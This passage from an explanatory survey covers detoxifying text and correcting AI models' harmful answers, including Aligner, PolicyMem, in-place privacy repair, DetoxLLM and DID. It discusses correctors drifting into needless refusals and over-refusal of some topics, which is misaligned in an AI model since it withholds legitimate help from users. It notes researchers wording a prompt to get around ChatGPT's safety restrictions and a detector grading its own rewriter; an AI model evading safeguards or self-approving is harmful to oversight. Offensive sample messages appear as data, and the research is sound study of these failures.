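These are real gains on the measures used, but the measures are crude. The test sentences all contained words from a list of harmful terms, and a rewrite counted as harmless if it contained no listed word. The edit that left "You're a waste of space" could therefore count as harmless. The meaning score measured word overlap with a human rewrite, and the fluency score mainly checked punctuation, spacing and leftover deletion marks. No people rated the results. The critics also ran on the same small model as the writers, so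 they may miss the same problems, even though they aren't told which role wrote what.

The results also don't show that the minimum scores help, because Wang doesn't report ranking the same rewrites by U with and without the minimums. The whole improvement could come from having three versions to choose from.

### Evidence on minimum requirements

In a closer test, from question answering, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, had a language model judge several candidate answers to a question. Under their rule, the judge's choice could replace the most common answer only if it appeared word for word in the retrieved evidence and the most common answer did not. If neither appeared there, the rule could use a separately produced answer that did. The rule produced 52 exactly correct answers out of 300, compared with 47 when the judge decided alone. This small gain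 just misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Adding a similar requirement to the reward for training a model made no difference.

A fixed minimum also creates a cliff edge. AMEND discards a rewrite that scores 0.71 for meaning and keeps one that scores 0.73, although no critic is that precise. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, use a smoother alternative called a soft minimum:

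soft minimum = −(1/k) × ln(average of e^(−k × score))

When k is close to zero this is the ordinary average, and as k grows it approaches the lowest score. With AMEND's weights and k set to 2, the change of subject scores 0.72 and the faithful rewrite 0.77, so the faithful rewrite ranks higher without any cut-off.

RVPO puts the scores on a common scale, then uses the formula in training, mainly for medical and scientific answers. Nobody seems to have tried the formula on detoxification. Montero and colleagues warn that it may amplify an unreliable scorer, because it gives the most weight to the lowest score. In detoxification, the lowest score could easily be the one for meaning, which may be low only because the edit rightly removed something.

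### Many small edits

A broad change can also be made as a series of narrow ones. Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to suggest edits that a writer can accept or reject one at a time. Each edit must pass separate tests for similarity to the original sentence, fluency and resemblance to human edits. The reward is a weighted sum of the share of edits that pass all three and the appropriateness of the argument after applying only those edits. An edit that fails any test therefore can't increase the reward by making the argument more appropriate.

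One round of edits made 42% of the arguments appropriate, according to a classifier. Feeding the output back into the model for 11 rounds raised that by 24 percentage points, but the arguments' similarity to the originals fell by 0.24. Each edit stayed fairly close to the text it changed, but the small differences added up. AMEND has some protection against this drift because its meaning critic always compares the rewrite with the original sentence.

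Three people compared versions of 100 arguments. Despite the drift, they ranked the version with 11 rounds of edits first 82% of the time and the version with one round first 9% of the time. Readers again preferred the text that had changed more, but the comparison left out the 2024 model trained on appropriateness alone, which readers had liked best in the earlier study. It therefore doesn't show that many small edits beat one broad rewrite.

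The main advantage of small edits is that the writer keeps control, and Ziegenbein and colleagues recommend that a person review every suggestion. An assistant's answer has no human author to review the edits, so accepting or rejecting them would have to be automated.

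## Correcting an assistant's answer after it is written

Software that decides whether to accept an edit has to evaluate the assistant's answer together with the question. "Keep going, the first week is always the hardest" is good advice for someone who finds jogging dull, but dangerous for someone who has just mentioned chest pain. A corrector, the model that turns a draft answer into a safer one, therefore receives the question along with the draft.

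Answers are also longer than most comments, and the dangerous part may be plain information. In example C, the courteous answer with dangerous instructions, the greeting and safety advice can stay, but the instructions have to go. The remaining text no longer answers the question, so a good correction often has to add something, such as a safe way for the user to get what they wanted. A comment editor would be overstepping if it added new content.

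### The correction loop

A complete correction system works like this:

1. The assistant writes a draft.
2. A detector reads the question and the draft. If it classifies the draft as safe, the user gets it unchanged.
3. If not, the detector passes on feedback, such as a description of the rule that the draft broke.
4. A rewriter produces a new answer from the question, the draft and the feedback.
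5. The detector checks the new answer. If it is still unsafe, the software repeats the feedback and the rewrite, up to a fixed number of attempts.
6. If every attempt fails, the user gets a standard refusal.

Bei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyMem*, built a system with all six steps. Many others leave some of them out.

The idea of a model editing its own answers goes back to Constitutional AI, a training method Anthropic published in 2022. The model criticises its answer against a written principle and then revises it. Anthropic used the revised answers as training data, so the editing happened before anyone used the finished assistant. Other researchers have since used the same prompts to revise answers when users request them. This needs no separate corrector, but each critique and revision makes the user wait longer, and a model that missed a problem while writing may miss it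 again while reviewing.

### Learning to correct from examples

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, trained a separate model to make the corrections. Each training example contains a question, an original answer and a corrected answer. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators wrote the corrections according to set principles, and left an answer alone if it already met them. Training minimises

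loss = −log p(corrected answer | original answer, question)

This is ordinary training on pairs, except that the model sees the draft as well as the question. It can copy the good parts of the draft and learn only how the better answer differs, which should be easier than learning to answer without a draft. To encourage copying, Ji and colleagues first trained Aligner on examples in which the "correction" was identical to the draft.

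One trained Aligner can correct the output of many assistants, including those available only through a paid service, because it works on their text and needs no access to their internal workings. Ji and colleagues tested it on 11 models, all now old. On two sets of safety questions, the 7-billion-parameter version improved harmlessness by an average of 23.8% and helpfulness by 21.9%. The paper's abstract gives 68.9% for helpfulness, but that figure matches the average for two other tests, of empathy and of reasoning about dialogues.

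Despite the average gains, helpfulness fell for three of the 11 models on HarmfulQA, one of the two sets of safety questions. For Llama2-70B-Chat, which its developers had already trained to be safe, Aligner raised harmlessness by 4.1% and lowered helpfulness by 6.6%. Aligner processes every answer, so even an assistant that rarely needs correcting risks a bad correction each time. Correcting only the answers that a detector flags as harmful reduces that risk, provided the detector doesn't raise too many false alarms.

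Ji and colleagues also used Constitutional AI's prompts to make models revise their own answers without further training. They report that Aligner did better than this self-revision on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

### One sentence at a time

A bad sentence early in an answer can make the rest of the answer worse. *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a corrector that copies or rewrites each sentence before the assistant writes the next one. The assistant then continues from the corrected version. If the first sentence of a draft promises step-by-step instructions for something dangerous, the corrector can replace it with an offer of safety advice, and the assistant will probably continue with the advice.

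Correcting an answer after it is written lets a small corrector rely on a large assistant for most of the content. A corrector with 2 billion parameters improved the harmlessness of Llama2-70B-chat by up to 36.0%, as judged by GPT-4. The gain in helpfulness is less certain, because Lou and colleagues report it as 41.2% in the abstract and 76.1% in the results.

After a certain number of sentences had been corrected, correcting more kept raising harmlessness but began to lower helpfulness, which Lou and colleagues attribute to answers becoming too long. The training data may also have contributed, since the models annotating it had instructions to "improve the neutral" sentences as well as rewrite the bad ones. A corrector that learns to improve harmless sentences will make changes that safety doesn't require.

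### Telling the rewriter what is wrong

A rewriter that knows only that an answer is "unsafe" has to guess which part to change. PolicyMem gives it a description of the rules that the answer seems to have broken. To find them, the detector turns the question and answer into a list of 256 numbers, z, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. It represents each policy, such as a rule against helping with violence, as a set of eight perpendicular directions in the same 256-dimensional space. The score for a policy p is

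eₚ = ‖Uₚᵀz‖²

where Uₚ holds the eight directions. The formula gives the share of z that lies along those directions, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

For example, if z had three numbers instead of 256 and each policy had one direction, z might be (0.8, 0.6, 0). If the violence policy's direction lay along the first axis and the privacy policy's along the third, their scores would be 0.8² = 0.64 and 0² = 0, and the software would give the rewriter the written policy on violence. In a sample of 400 unsafe answers, the policies that annotators had marked as broken scored 0.618 on average, and the other policies averaged 0.098.

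The detector classifies an answer using only seven numbers that summarise these scores, such as the highest and the average. This makes each classification easy to trace to particular policies, but it also means the detector cannot detect harm that raises none of the scores.

Feedback can also be a written explanation. *Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone app in which a language model coaches people to exercise more. A toxicity classifier would be of little use here because the messages are friendly, but they can still encourage someone to exercise through an injury or praise an unhealthy weight-loss goal. The app checks each message with five prompts, one for each type of risk, and each prompt produces a verdict and a reason. If any verdict is "harmful", a revision prompt receives the message, the reasons and the conversation so far.

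A third approach uses a separate corrector for each kind of harm. In *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (September 2026), Campbell, Abbas and colleagues trained correctors for profanity, sexual content, social bias, unethical behaviour, violence and a general category called "harm". A router chooses among them, with an F1 score above 80%. The router and the correctors are adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to the assistant's own model. They take effect only after a trigger phrase, so the software can reuse its earlier calculations for the conversation. This keeps the delay before a correction starts to appear constant as the conversation gets longer.

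The system corrects only one harm per answer. If an answer insults a group and also explains how to commit fraud, the system would send it to the corrector for one of these harms, and the other might remain. A second pass could address the remaining harm, but the second corrector could undo some of the first one's changes.

### How good the corrected answers are

Bei and colleagues asked two outside models, o3 and GPT-5.2, to score corrected answers from 1 to 4 for safety, for keeping legitimate information from the draft, and for helping with the safe part of the request. A rewrite counted as good if it scored at least 3 on every criterion that applied. Each rewriter had one attempt per answer. The table gives averages over five collections of questions with model answers.

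| Rewriter | Safety | Information kept | Helpfulness | Good rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompt only | 2.59 | 3.65 | 2.26 | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, prompt only | 2.92 | 3.67 | 2.46 | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompt only | 3.49 | 3.56 | 2.88 | 69.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, taught by GPT-4o | 3.80 | 3.48 | 2.83 | 69.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, taught by PolicyMem's detector | 3.98 | 3.50 | 2.84 | 76.8% |

Training made the small Qwen model far safer and considerably more helpful, though its rewrites kept slightly less information. Nearly a quarter of PolicyMem's rewrites still weren't good. A rewrite that fails on safety scores 2 or less out of 4, and the average safety score was 3.98, so at most about 1% of rewrites can have failed that way. The other 22% or so must have lost legitimate information or given too little help.

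The information score is also inflated. Judges had to give a 4 when the draft contained nothing legitimate to keep, so the average for drafts with useful content is probably below 3.50.

Campbell and colleagues used a less demanding test. Two judge models compared each corrected answer with the harmful draft and chose the better one by the standard for that type of harm. A bare refusal would beat most harmful drafts in this comparison, because the test did not measure whether the useful content survived. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that a correction focused on one harm might miss things like relevance to the question.

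Even on this test, the specialised correctors had no clear advantage. With a Llama model as the judge, the trained system built on Granite 3.3 2B won between 76% and 99% of comparisons on questions from the SafeRLHF dataset, depending on the type of harm. The same Granite model with only a prompt won between 93% and 100%. The prompted model equalled or beat the trained system for every type of harm and with both judges. The individual correctors did about as well as the prompted model when Campbell and colleagues tested them without the router, so routing mistakes probably account for much of the gap.

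The training data may also teach these correctors to replace answers instead of editing them. Campbell and colleagues took questions that had both a safe and an unsafe answer and used the safe one as the "correction". The two were separate answers, so the safe one might keep nothing from the unsafe one. Aligner's examples are better suited to editing because each correction started from the draft.

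### The drafts that the detector misses

Jörke and colleagues ran Bloom's revision prompt ten times on each of 50 harmful messages written by outside researchers. One of the 500 revisions (0.20%) was still classified as harmful. On 200 harmful messages from their own validation set, the rate was 1.15%. The classifier was presumably Bloom's own filter, so these results show that revised messages usually pass that filter, and are only indirect evidence that revision protects the user.

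They also leave out the harmful messages that the filter never flags. The filter caught 96% of the outside researchers' harmful messages. The other 4% would reach the user unrevised, about 20 times the share that stayed harmful after revision. Jörke and colleagues could therefore reduce the harm that users see much more by improving the detector than by improving the rewriter.

The filter also flagged safe messages. Its precision was 0.78, meaning that 22% of the messages it flagged were labelled safe. These were about 13 of the 50 safe messages in the test. After Jörke and colleagues corrected some labels, the number of false alarms fell to about six. But half of the test messages were harmful, and in ordinary use nearly all of a coach's messages should be safe. Even a modest rate of false alarms could mean that most revisions change messages that had nothing wrong with them.

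### Repairing an answer while the user reads it

Assistants usually show an answer word by word as they write it. A corrector that needs the finished draft must either make the user wait or let them read the harmful version first. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Sanitize Your Responses* by monitoring and repairing the answer as it appears. They built the system to stop leaks of private information, which can do harm without any offensive words. In one of their tests, a model has to work out someone's age or location from comments that person wrote.

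A small classifier reads the assistant's internal representation of the text after each token and estimates the probability of a leak. The software interrupts the assistant when the average over the last k tokens exceeds a threshold. For example, if k is 4, the threshold is 0.5, and the probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the average after four tokens is exactly 0.5, so the assistant continues. After the fifth token, the average of the last four is 0.7, and the software stops it. Averaging prevents a single odd token from causing an interruption, but the leak has already begun by the time the software stops the assistant.

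The software therefore always holds back the most recent tokens. When it interrupts the assistant, it deletes these tokens and inserts an instruction for that type of leak. The assistant then has to continue from the text already on the screen. The user sees only a short pause, so the answer reads smoothly, but the user can't tell that it was corrected.

The table compares this method with Self-Defense, in which a model reviews its finished answer. The figures are averages over four models, and lower leak scores are better. MT-Bench tests general ability and has a maximum score of 10.

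| | Leaks from examples in the prompt | Guesses about a person | Leaks from earlier conversations | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 48.29 | 45.00 | 28.78 | 7.05 |
| Self-Defense | 18.10 | 22.08 | 8.58 | 6.20 |
| In-place repair | 7.88 | 3.00 | 1.67 | 7.04 |

In-place repair leaked less and barely affected general ability, whereas reviewing finished answers made ordinary answers noticeably worse. Part of the advantage probably comes from the classifier, which is specialised for detecting these leaks and was about 97% accurate. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of repairing an answer early.

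In the evaluation of SafeCoDe, a method that steers a model during generation, a GPT-4o rewriter applied after generation did worse than the steering. One plausible reason is that a rewriter starts from the draft's interpretation of the question, while steering can change the answer before the model has committed to it.

In-place repair may also work less well for example C than for privacy leaks. A home address is a few tokens long, so the software can hold all of it back, but a dangerous procedure may become recognisable only at the fourth step, after the user has read the first three. Fu and colleagues tested only privacy leaks, so we don't know how often this would happen.

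### When the same model detects and approves

PolicyMem uses the same detector to find harmful answers, decide whether the rewrites are safe, and choose the rewriter's training material. During training, the rewriter wrote several versions of each answer and learned from the one the detector rated safest. It later trained on pairs of accepted and rejected versions. The detector accepted 99.1% of the rewrites at the first attempt and at least 99.9% within three, which is unsurprising because its own ratings had guided the rewriter's training.

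If the detector misses a certain kind of harm, it will approve both drafts and rewrites that contain it, and train the rewriter to treat such answers as acceptable. This is an inference from how the system works, which Bei and colleagues didn't test directly.

The outside judges' safety score of 3.98 suggests that the detector didn't approve many bad rewrites. But the judges scored only rewrites of flagged answers, so their scores don't cover the harmful answers that the detector missed. On WildGuardMix, one of the five collections, the larger versions of the detector had an F1 score of only about 0.75 for unsafe answers.

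Retrying also gives the detector more chances to accept a harmful rewrite. If a detector wrongly accepts 5% of harmful rewrites and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of three harmful rewrites is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. PolicyMem rarely needs a second attempt, so retries add little risk there. The risk would be greater for a weaker rewriter with a high retry limit.

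One remedy is to have a different model approve the result, as Lek and colleagues did by using Qwen3Guard to check LLaDA-Guard's edits. This helps only if the two models make different mistakes, and two guard models trained on similar data may well miss the same things.

### Corrections that turn into refusals

Refusing is the easiest way to make an answer safe, so a corrector that learns only from safety scores could learn to refuse everything. PolicyMem's detector chose training examples by safety alone, and Campbell and colleagues' comparisons would also reward a refusal. Neither study measured whether this happens, so the risk is again an inference from the incentives.

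PolicyMem's loop sends only 0.1% of flagged answers to the standard refusal, but that figure may undercount refusals, because a rewrite can itself be a refusal and the detector would accept it. In one published example, the rewriter declines a request involving physical harm and suggests a doctor or a professionally supervised theatre production instead. That seems a good answer to a request that might have come from an actor, but the same response to a harmless question would still be a refusal, even if a polite one.

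The helpfulness scores suggest that PolicyMem's rewriter has not gone very far in this direction. The judges had to give a blanket refusal a 1 whenever safe help was possible. Training raised the average score from 2.26 to 2.84, which is still below the 3 given to an answer that deals with most of the safe parts of a request. Counting refusals among the accepted rewrites, separately for requests with and without a safe part, would show how much of the shortfall refusals cause.

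Correction can also counteract refusals. Ji and colleagues found that Aligner improved some of GPT-4's overcautious answers by adding information. Aligner learned from corrections meant to be helpful as well as harmless, which probably explains the difference. A developer who wants to avoid needless refusals should therefore consider helpfulness when choosing training examples as well as when testing the finished system.

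### Harmful details in a politer answer

The opposite failure is a rewrite that sounds responsible but still contains the dangerous part. Bei and colleagues give an example from Qwen3-4B, which had a prompt but no special training. Its rewrite acknowledged that the actions could have serious consequences but left the harmful instructions intact.

This doesn't seem to be an isolated case. Qwen3-4B averaged 2.92 for safety, just below the score for fixing most of a draft's safety problems, and the smaller Qwen2.5-3B averaged 2.59. These two models also kept more of the legitimate information than the other models, probably because they changed little.

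Telling the rewriter which policy the draft broke is not enough to prevent this, because a model can respond to a rule against violence by adding a warning about violence. It also helps to identify the passages that make the draft harmful. PolicyMem can estimate which ones do through leave-one-out masking, hiding one passage at a time and measuring how much the policy's score changes. In the same example, the two passages with the largest effect were the ones that contained usable methods for causing harm. The software could repeat the test on the rewrite to check whether any passage still gives usable instructions despite the new warnings.

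## When the harm is in the meaning and not the wording

A text is detoxifiable if it can be made harmless without changing its meaning. This is usually possible for a rude complaint, but may not be for a prejudiced claim. An editing system therefore needs to judge whether a harmless version exists and, if so, write it.

The problem arises from a short argument:

1. Some texts express a proposition that is harmful however politely anyone words it.
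2. A rewrite keeps the meaning of such a text only if it still expresses that proposition.
3. So every rewrite that keeps the meaning is harmful, and every harmless rewrite changes the meaning.

The invented post "No landlord in this street should accept tenants from Northfield" contains no rude words to remove. An editing system could change the meaning ("Landlords in this street should check references"), withhold the post, or keep the harm in milder words ("Tenants from Northfield may not be the best fit for this street"). The milder version is probably the worst result, but it might get the best joint score because it stays close to the original and a toxicity classifier would probably not flag it.

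The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject one of the first two steps. Wording affects how much damage some claims do, so a milder version can reduce the harm without removing it. But most of the disagreement is about the second step and how much of the meaning a rewrite has to keep.

### Separating the harmless part

One objection is that most messages mix harmful and harmless content, and an editor can separate the two. Suppose someone writes, "The bus was forty minutes late again. That's what happens when they hire drivers from Northfield." Deleting the second sentence changes the meaning, but it removes only the harmful part, so the objection is right about this message. If the aim is to preserve the harmless meaning, the argument rules out a rewrite only when there is no harmless meaning to preserve.

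It is harder to say how common such messages are. In *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora*, Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues (2024) had annotators review toxic posts in five languages and rewrite the ones they considered detoxifiable.

| Language | Toxic posts | Detoxifiable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 3,521 | 1,103 | 31% |
| Amharic | 2,995 | 1,000 | 33% |
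| Hindi | 2,328 | 1,007 | 43% |
| Arabic | 2,100 | 1,181 | 56% |
| Chinese | 1,380 | 1,000 | 72% |

The differences probably come more from how the researchers chose the posts than from the languages. The German posts were mostly hostile comments on politics, while the Chinese ones had passed a filter that rejected any comment made up mostly of toxic words. Some of the totals are also round numbers, so they may have been collection targets.

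The shares probably understate how often an editor could save part of a message. The annotators had to preserve as much content as possible, and the project covered vulgar language but not deep insults or hatred of groups. Under those rules, an annotator might well reject the message about the bus, even though half of it is a reasonable complaint.

The list *en non detoxified* contains about 12,000 of the English samples that ParaDetox workers marked as impossible to rewrite. The workers could say that a text was not toxic, that it was unclear, or that the insult was too deeply built into the message. One entry calls the French a nation of misogynists, and removing the insult would leave nothing to keep. Some of the other verdicts are debatable. For example, one entry says that Hawaii will have to pay, "not this fool", and replacing "this fool" with "him" would remove the insult and keep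 the point.

Separating the harmful part of a text from the rest also has a limit, because harmless information can become dangerous in context. An invented example is the post "She finishes work at nine and walks home alone. Somebody should teach her a lesson." If an editor deletes only the threat, readers can still learn when to find her alone.

### How much meaning has to survive

Logacheva and colleagues give "Are you that dumb you can't figure it out?" as an example of a sentence that can't be detoxified without changing its meaning. The rewrite "Can't you figure it out?" keeps the question and the impatience but drops the claim about the person's intelligence. It succeeds only if that claim wasn't part of the meaning worth keeping.

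Researchers answer this differently. Lai-Lopez, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025*, count "You're wrong" as a successful rewrite of "You're an idiot", whereas the list of rejected ParaDetox sentences includes one with almost the same meaning. El-Haj interprets insults even more generously. In one example, "No, you are the dog, you pig" becomes a statement that the other person is behaving unacceptably. The original doesn't mention behaviour, so the rewrite adds a criticism the writer may not have intended.

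Whether a text can be detoxified therefore depends partly on how generously the editor interprets it. A generous interpretation is reasonable when an app suggests calmer wording to an author, who can reject it. It is riskier when software publishes the new version under the author's name.

### When only the vulgar word goes

Lai-Lopez and colleagues built their system for the TextDetox 2025 competition, where it came ninth. The system marks listed toxic words, and a version of mT0 rewrites the sentence with instructions to focus on them. A classifier then checks the result and sends it back for another rewrite if it still seems toxic.

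In one error published by Lai-Lopez and colleagues, the original message demands that someone describe the size of her breasts and promises to stop in return. The system changed only the slang word, replacing it with "breasts". The demand is unchanged, so this is a clear case of residual harm, although Lai-Lopez and colleagues discuss it under over-detoxification. Telling a system to concentrate on marked words makes this kind of mistake more likely.

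The suggested improvement is "Tell me about yourself and I'll stop." This removes the sexual content by changing what the writer asks for, but it still pressures the recipient. If a system identified the original message as a sexual demand, that would be a good reason to withhold it.

In another error, a vulgar insult aimed at all New Zealanders became "New Zealanders need to get a mention", which Lai-Lopez and colleagues say retains an underlying stereotype. The output still singles out the nationality, but it no longer makes a recognisable accusation, so it is at least as much a case of lost meaning. "New Zealanders are unpleasant people" would be a clearer example of a stereotype that remains after the vulgar word is removed.

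The rewrite can also introduce a new accusation. An insult about "worthless scum" became "People like you can't keep vandalizing it", although the original phrase doesn't mention vandalism. The second rewrite sometimes ignored the input and produced a generic line such as "Please be kind". These are selected examples, so they show how such a system can fail but not how often.

### Italian posts with no harmless version

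In *DETOXIFY-IT*, De Ruvo, Muti and colleagues (2025) rewrote 600 Italian posts by hand and described others they considered impossible to rewrite. In one, the writer says with a lot of swearing that a woman and her mentality are disgusting, and tells her to die. Removing the swear words would leave the contempt and the death wish, and the post says nothing else. Another post is just as vulgar but easy to clean up, because it only calls someone a legend.

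Hate speech labels did not reliably show which posts could be detoxified, so De Ruvo and colleagues filtered the Twitter posts using Perspective API scores. They kept posts that scored between 0.15 and 0.7 for toxicity, but excluded those above 0.5 for attacks on identity or above 0.2 for threats. They also discarded tweets that one source's annotators had labelled as sexual harassment, dominance or discredit, judging them too hateful to rewrite.

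This is a practical way to find suitable material, but the scores measure how toxic a post seems, not whether it has a harmless version. A very vulgar compliment could score too high despite being easy to fix, and a polite call to exclude tenants from Northfield could score low despite being impossible to fix. The filter also leaves the finished dataset with little evidence about the hardest posts.

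De Ruvo and colleagues prompted two language models to first decide whether a post could become less toxic without changing its meaning. The models had to answer yes or no, and rewrite the post only if the answer was yes. The published results don't show how often they said no or whether they were right.

### DetoxLLM

In *A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations*, Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024) present DetoxLLM, a system that rewrites every text and then warns the user if the meaning seems to have changed.

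They collected toxic and harmless posts from ten sources and had ChatGPT write the opposite version of each. They worded the prompt to get around ChatGPT's safety restrictions. They filtered the pairs with six classifiers trained on different platforms, keeping a pair only if at least one classified the toxic version as toxic and all six classified the harmless version as harmless. This left about 6,700 pairs from Wikipedia, Reddit and Twitter for training. They used posts from the seven other sources for testing.

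DetoxLLM's training data, unlike ParaDetox's, includes texts that cannot be made harmless without changing their meaning, each paired with a harmless version that changes it. ChatGPT explained why each toxic text was toxic and judged whether the two versions had the same meaning. Llama 2 7B learned to write the explanation before the rewrite. BERT, a smaller model, learned from ChatGPT's judgements to detect changes of meaning.

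The table compares the results on the seven unfamiliar sources.

| Model | Harmless | Similarity | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART trained on ParaDetox | 68% | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Llama 2 trained on ParaDetox | 73% | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Llama 2 trained on the new pairs, no explanations | 92% | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| DetoxLLM | 96% | 0.58 | 0.55 |

DetoxLLM removes far more toxicity than the models trained on human rewrites, but it also changes the text much more. The same Llama model trained on ParaDetox has a higher joint score, but Khondaker and colleagues prefer DetoxLLM because they consider harmless output more important than keeping every part of the input. Human raters also judged 67.5% of DetoxLLM's rewrites of detoxifiable texts to be harmless and faithful, compared with 40.6% for the older BART model.

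A system that changes the meaning this often needs a reliable warning when it does. The detector was right about 82.7% of test pairs, so it misjudged roughly one in six. The best comparison model, trained on ordinary paraphrases, was right about 79.3%, so the detector's special training helped only a little.

Even 82.7% may overstate how well the detector recognises changes in meaning. The pairs that were supposed to match came from human rewriters, who tend to change very little, while DetoxLLM wrote the harmless versions of the sentences that people had rejected. The detector could therefore do fairly well by picking up heavier editing instead of changes in meaning.

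### Disguised spellings and implicit hate

Khondaker and colleagues also tested insults with symbols replacing letters or inserted between them. They wrote 15 such texts and checked the rewrites by hand. DetoxLLM produced 12 rewrites that were harmless and kept the meaning, compared with 8 for the new BART model and 2 for the older BART model. The older model mostly copied the disguised word.

Even when DetoxLLM recognised a disguised insult, its rewrite could change the meaning. One text used a disguised spelling of "idiot" to describe someone who no longer believed in national sovereignty. DetoxLLM replaced the insult with "I", so the sentence described the writer's own beliefs instead.

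A larger test used 5,000 sentences generated from templates such as "What a ..." followed by a disguised insult. One classifier accepted 97.2% of DetoxLLM's rewrites and 93.3% of the older model's. But the older model had handled only two of the 15 texts in the manual check, so the classifier probably missed many disguised words that remained. The sentences also contained little besides the insult, so they are a poor test of whether a rewrite keeps the meaning.

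Khondaker and colleagues used ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements that are often hateful without using hateful words, to test implicit hate. DetoxLLM had the highest share of rewrites that passed the classifiers, and its rewrites stayed fairly similar to the originals. This combination is hard to interpret because, if the harm is the claim itself, high similarity could mean the claim is still there and the classifier missed it.

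### DID

Ke, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *To Paraphrase or Not*, reverse the order. Their system, DID, decides whether a comment is detoxifiable before it tries to rewrite it, and filters out comments that are not. A language model receives the comment and a label for its type of toxicity, and considers three questions:

- **Malicious intent:** Is the comment so malicious that no harmless version could keep its meaning?
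- **Loss of value:** Would removing the harm also remove the main point?
- **Lack of content:** Is the comment spam or gibberish, with nothing worth rewriting?

If the comment passes, the model identifies the harmful intent, including anything implied by metaphors or emoji, and writes a new version. A toxicity classifier scores the result. If the score is too high, DID returns to the first step with a record of what it tried and either rewrites the comment again or filters it out.

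Ke and colleagues illustrate this with a comment that girls are obsessed with Ivy League degrees and that marriage doesn't require a Harvard diploma. The first rewrite said that women tend to overvalue such degrees, which kept the stereotype in politer words, and the classifier rejected it. The second said that "some individuals" regard the degrees highly, but that the writer doesn't think they are essential to a good marriage. This separates the opinion about marriage from the generalisation about women, as suggested in the objection to the argument.

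They tested DID on 1,000 toxic comments from Xiaohongshu, a large Chinese social platform, and 1,000 English comments from Jigsaw. Both tests used stored comments, so the Xiaohongshu test is evidence of how DID handles a platform's real comments, but not of how it would perform in a live service. In the table, a rewrite counts as a success if a toxicity classifier accepts it. The last column also counts correct decisions to filter as successes.

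| Comments | Model | Plain rewriting | DID, rewrites only | DID, all comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaohongshu | Llama 3.3 70B | 47.8% | 62.0% | 77.4% |
| Xiaohongshu | DeepSeek-R1 | 45.9% | 73.0% | 92.3% |
| Jigsaw | Llama 3.3 70B | 79.2% | 85.6% | 95.2% |
| Jigsaw | DeepSeek-R1 | 57.6% | 77.6% | 87.1% |

DetoxLLM succeeded with only 15% of the Xiaohongshu comments. But it was trained on English data, so the comparison is weak evidence about the two approaches.

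DID's overall success rate depends heavily on how often it filters. Ke and colleagues don't report this, but one can estimate it by assuming that every decision to filter counted as correct. With DeepSeek-R1 on Xiaohongshu, the share of filtered comments would be

(92.3 − 73.0) / (100 − 73.0) ≈ 72%

DID would then have rewritten only 28% of the comments. It would have successfully rewritten about 21% of all the comments, compared with 46% for plain rewriting. DID's better score would therefore come from removing comments, and a system that removed every comment would score 100%. Rewriting fewer comments could still be right if most of them had no harmless version with the same meaning. The classifier doesn't check whether the meaning was kept, so plain rewriting's 46% may include comments whose meaning changed.

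A test with Llama on the Xiaohongshu comments measured what each step contributed. Letting the model filter raised overall success from 47.8% to 69.4%, but the success rate of the rewrites rose only to 49.3%. Extracting the harmful intent raised the rewrite success rate to 58.3%, and the repair loop raised it to 62.0%. Filtering accounts for most of the overall gain, while extracting the harmful intent improves the rewrites most.

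Some evidence suggests that DID filters the right comments. On a sample from Xiaohongshu, its judgements agreed closely with human ones (kappa of 0.80). Its results on ParaDetox are less reassuring. Overall success there was 96.8%, compared with 94.3% for rewrites alone, so some decisions to filter must have counted as correct. But the ParaDetox pairs contain only sentences that people managed to rewrite. If the test used those sentences, DID got credit for filtering texts that had a harmless version.

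### What a wrong judgement costs

If a system wrongly classifies a text as detoxifiable, its rewrite will either change the meaning or keep the harm. Changing the meaning attributes to the author something they didn't say. If the harm remains in polite words, the comment still reaches the people it attacks and may be harder for later filters to detect. DetoxLLM's warning reduces the risk of misattribution if the author sees it and can reject the rewrite, but it doesn't address harm that remains in a faithful paraphrase.

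If the system wrongly decides that a text is not detoxifiable and withholds it, the harmless content is lost. The shop never sees the complaint about the late parcel, so the customer gets no reply. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* found that nationality and religion were over-represented among refusals, so a language model that judges detoxifiability might wrongly withhold posts about them more often than posts on other topics.

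A model's refusal to rewrite a text is also poor evidence that the text has no harmless version. *LLM in the Loop* dropped the toxic sentences from ParaDetox that a language model refused to rewrite, treating them as possibly meaningless or "inherently irredeemable", but the model may have been too cautious.

The right balance depends on the relative costs. Let p be the probability that a text has no acceptable harmless version, R the cost of rewriting such a text anyway, and W the cost of withholding a text that did have one. Withholding is better when p × R is greater than (1 − p) × W, or

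p > W / (W + R)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the system should withhold a text when p is above 50%. That threshold may be about right for a rude complaint. If a bad rewrite is 19 times as bad as the other mistake, as it could easily be for an assistant's answer with dangerous instructions, the threshold falls to 5%. After withholding such an answer, the assistant can write a new one that offers safe help.

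## Whether readers can still see the harm after an edit

A good edit can still mislead people about what happened. For example, a shop manager may never learn that customers are abusing the staff. Whether anyone can still see the harm depends on what the software shows the reader of the edited text, its author, and the overseer, such as a moderator or an outside auditor.

### Five ways to present an edit

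A developer can present an edit in at least five ways, and can combine most of them.

| Presentation | Reader learns | Author learns | Overseer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent replacement | Nothing, and takes the new words for the author's | Nothing, unless they notice the change | Nothing |
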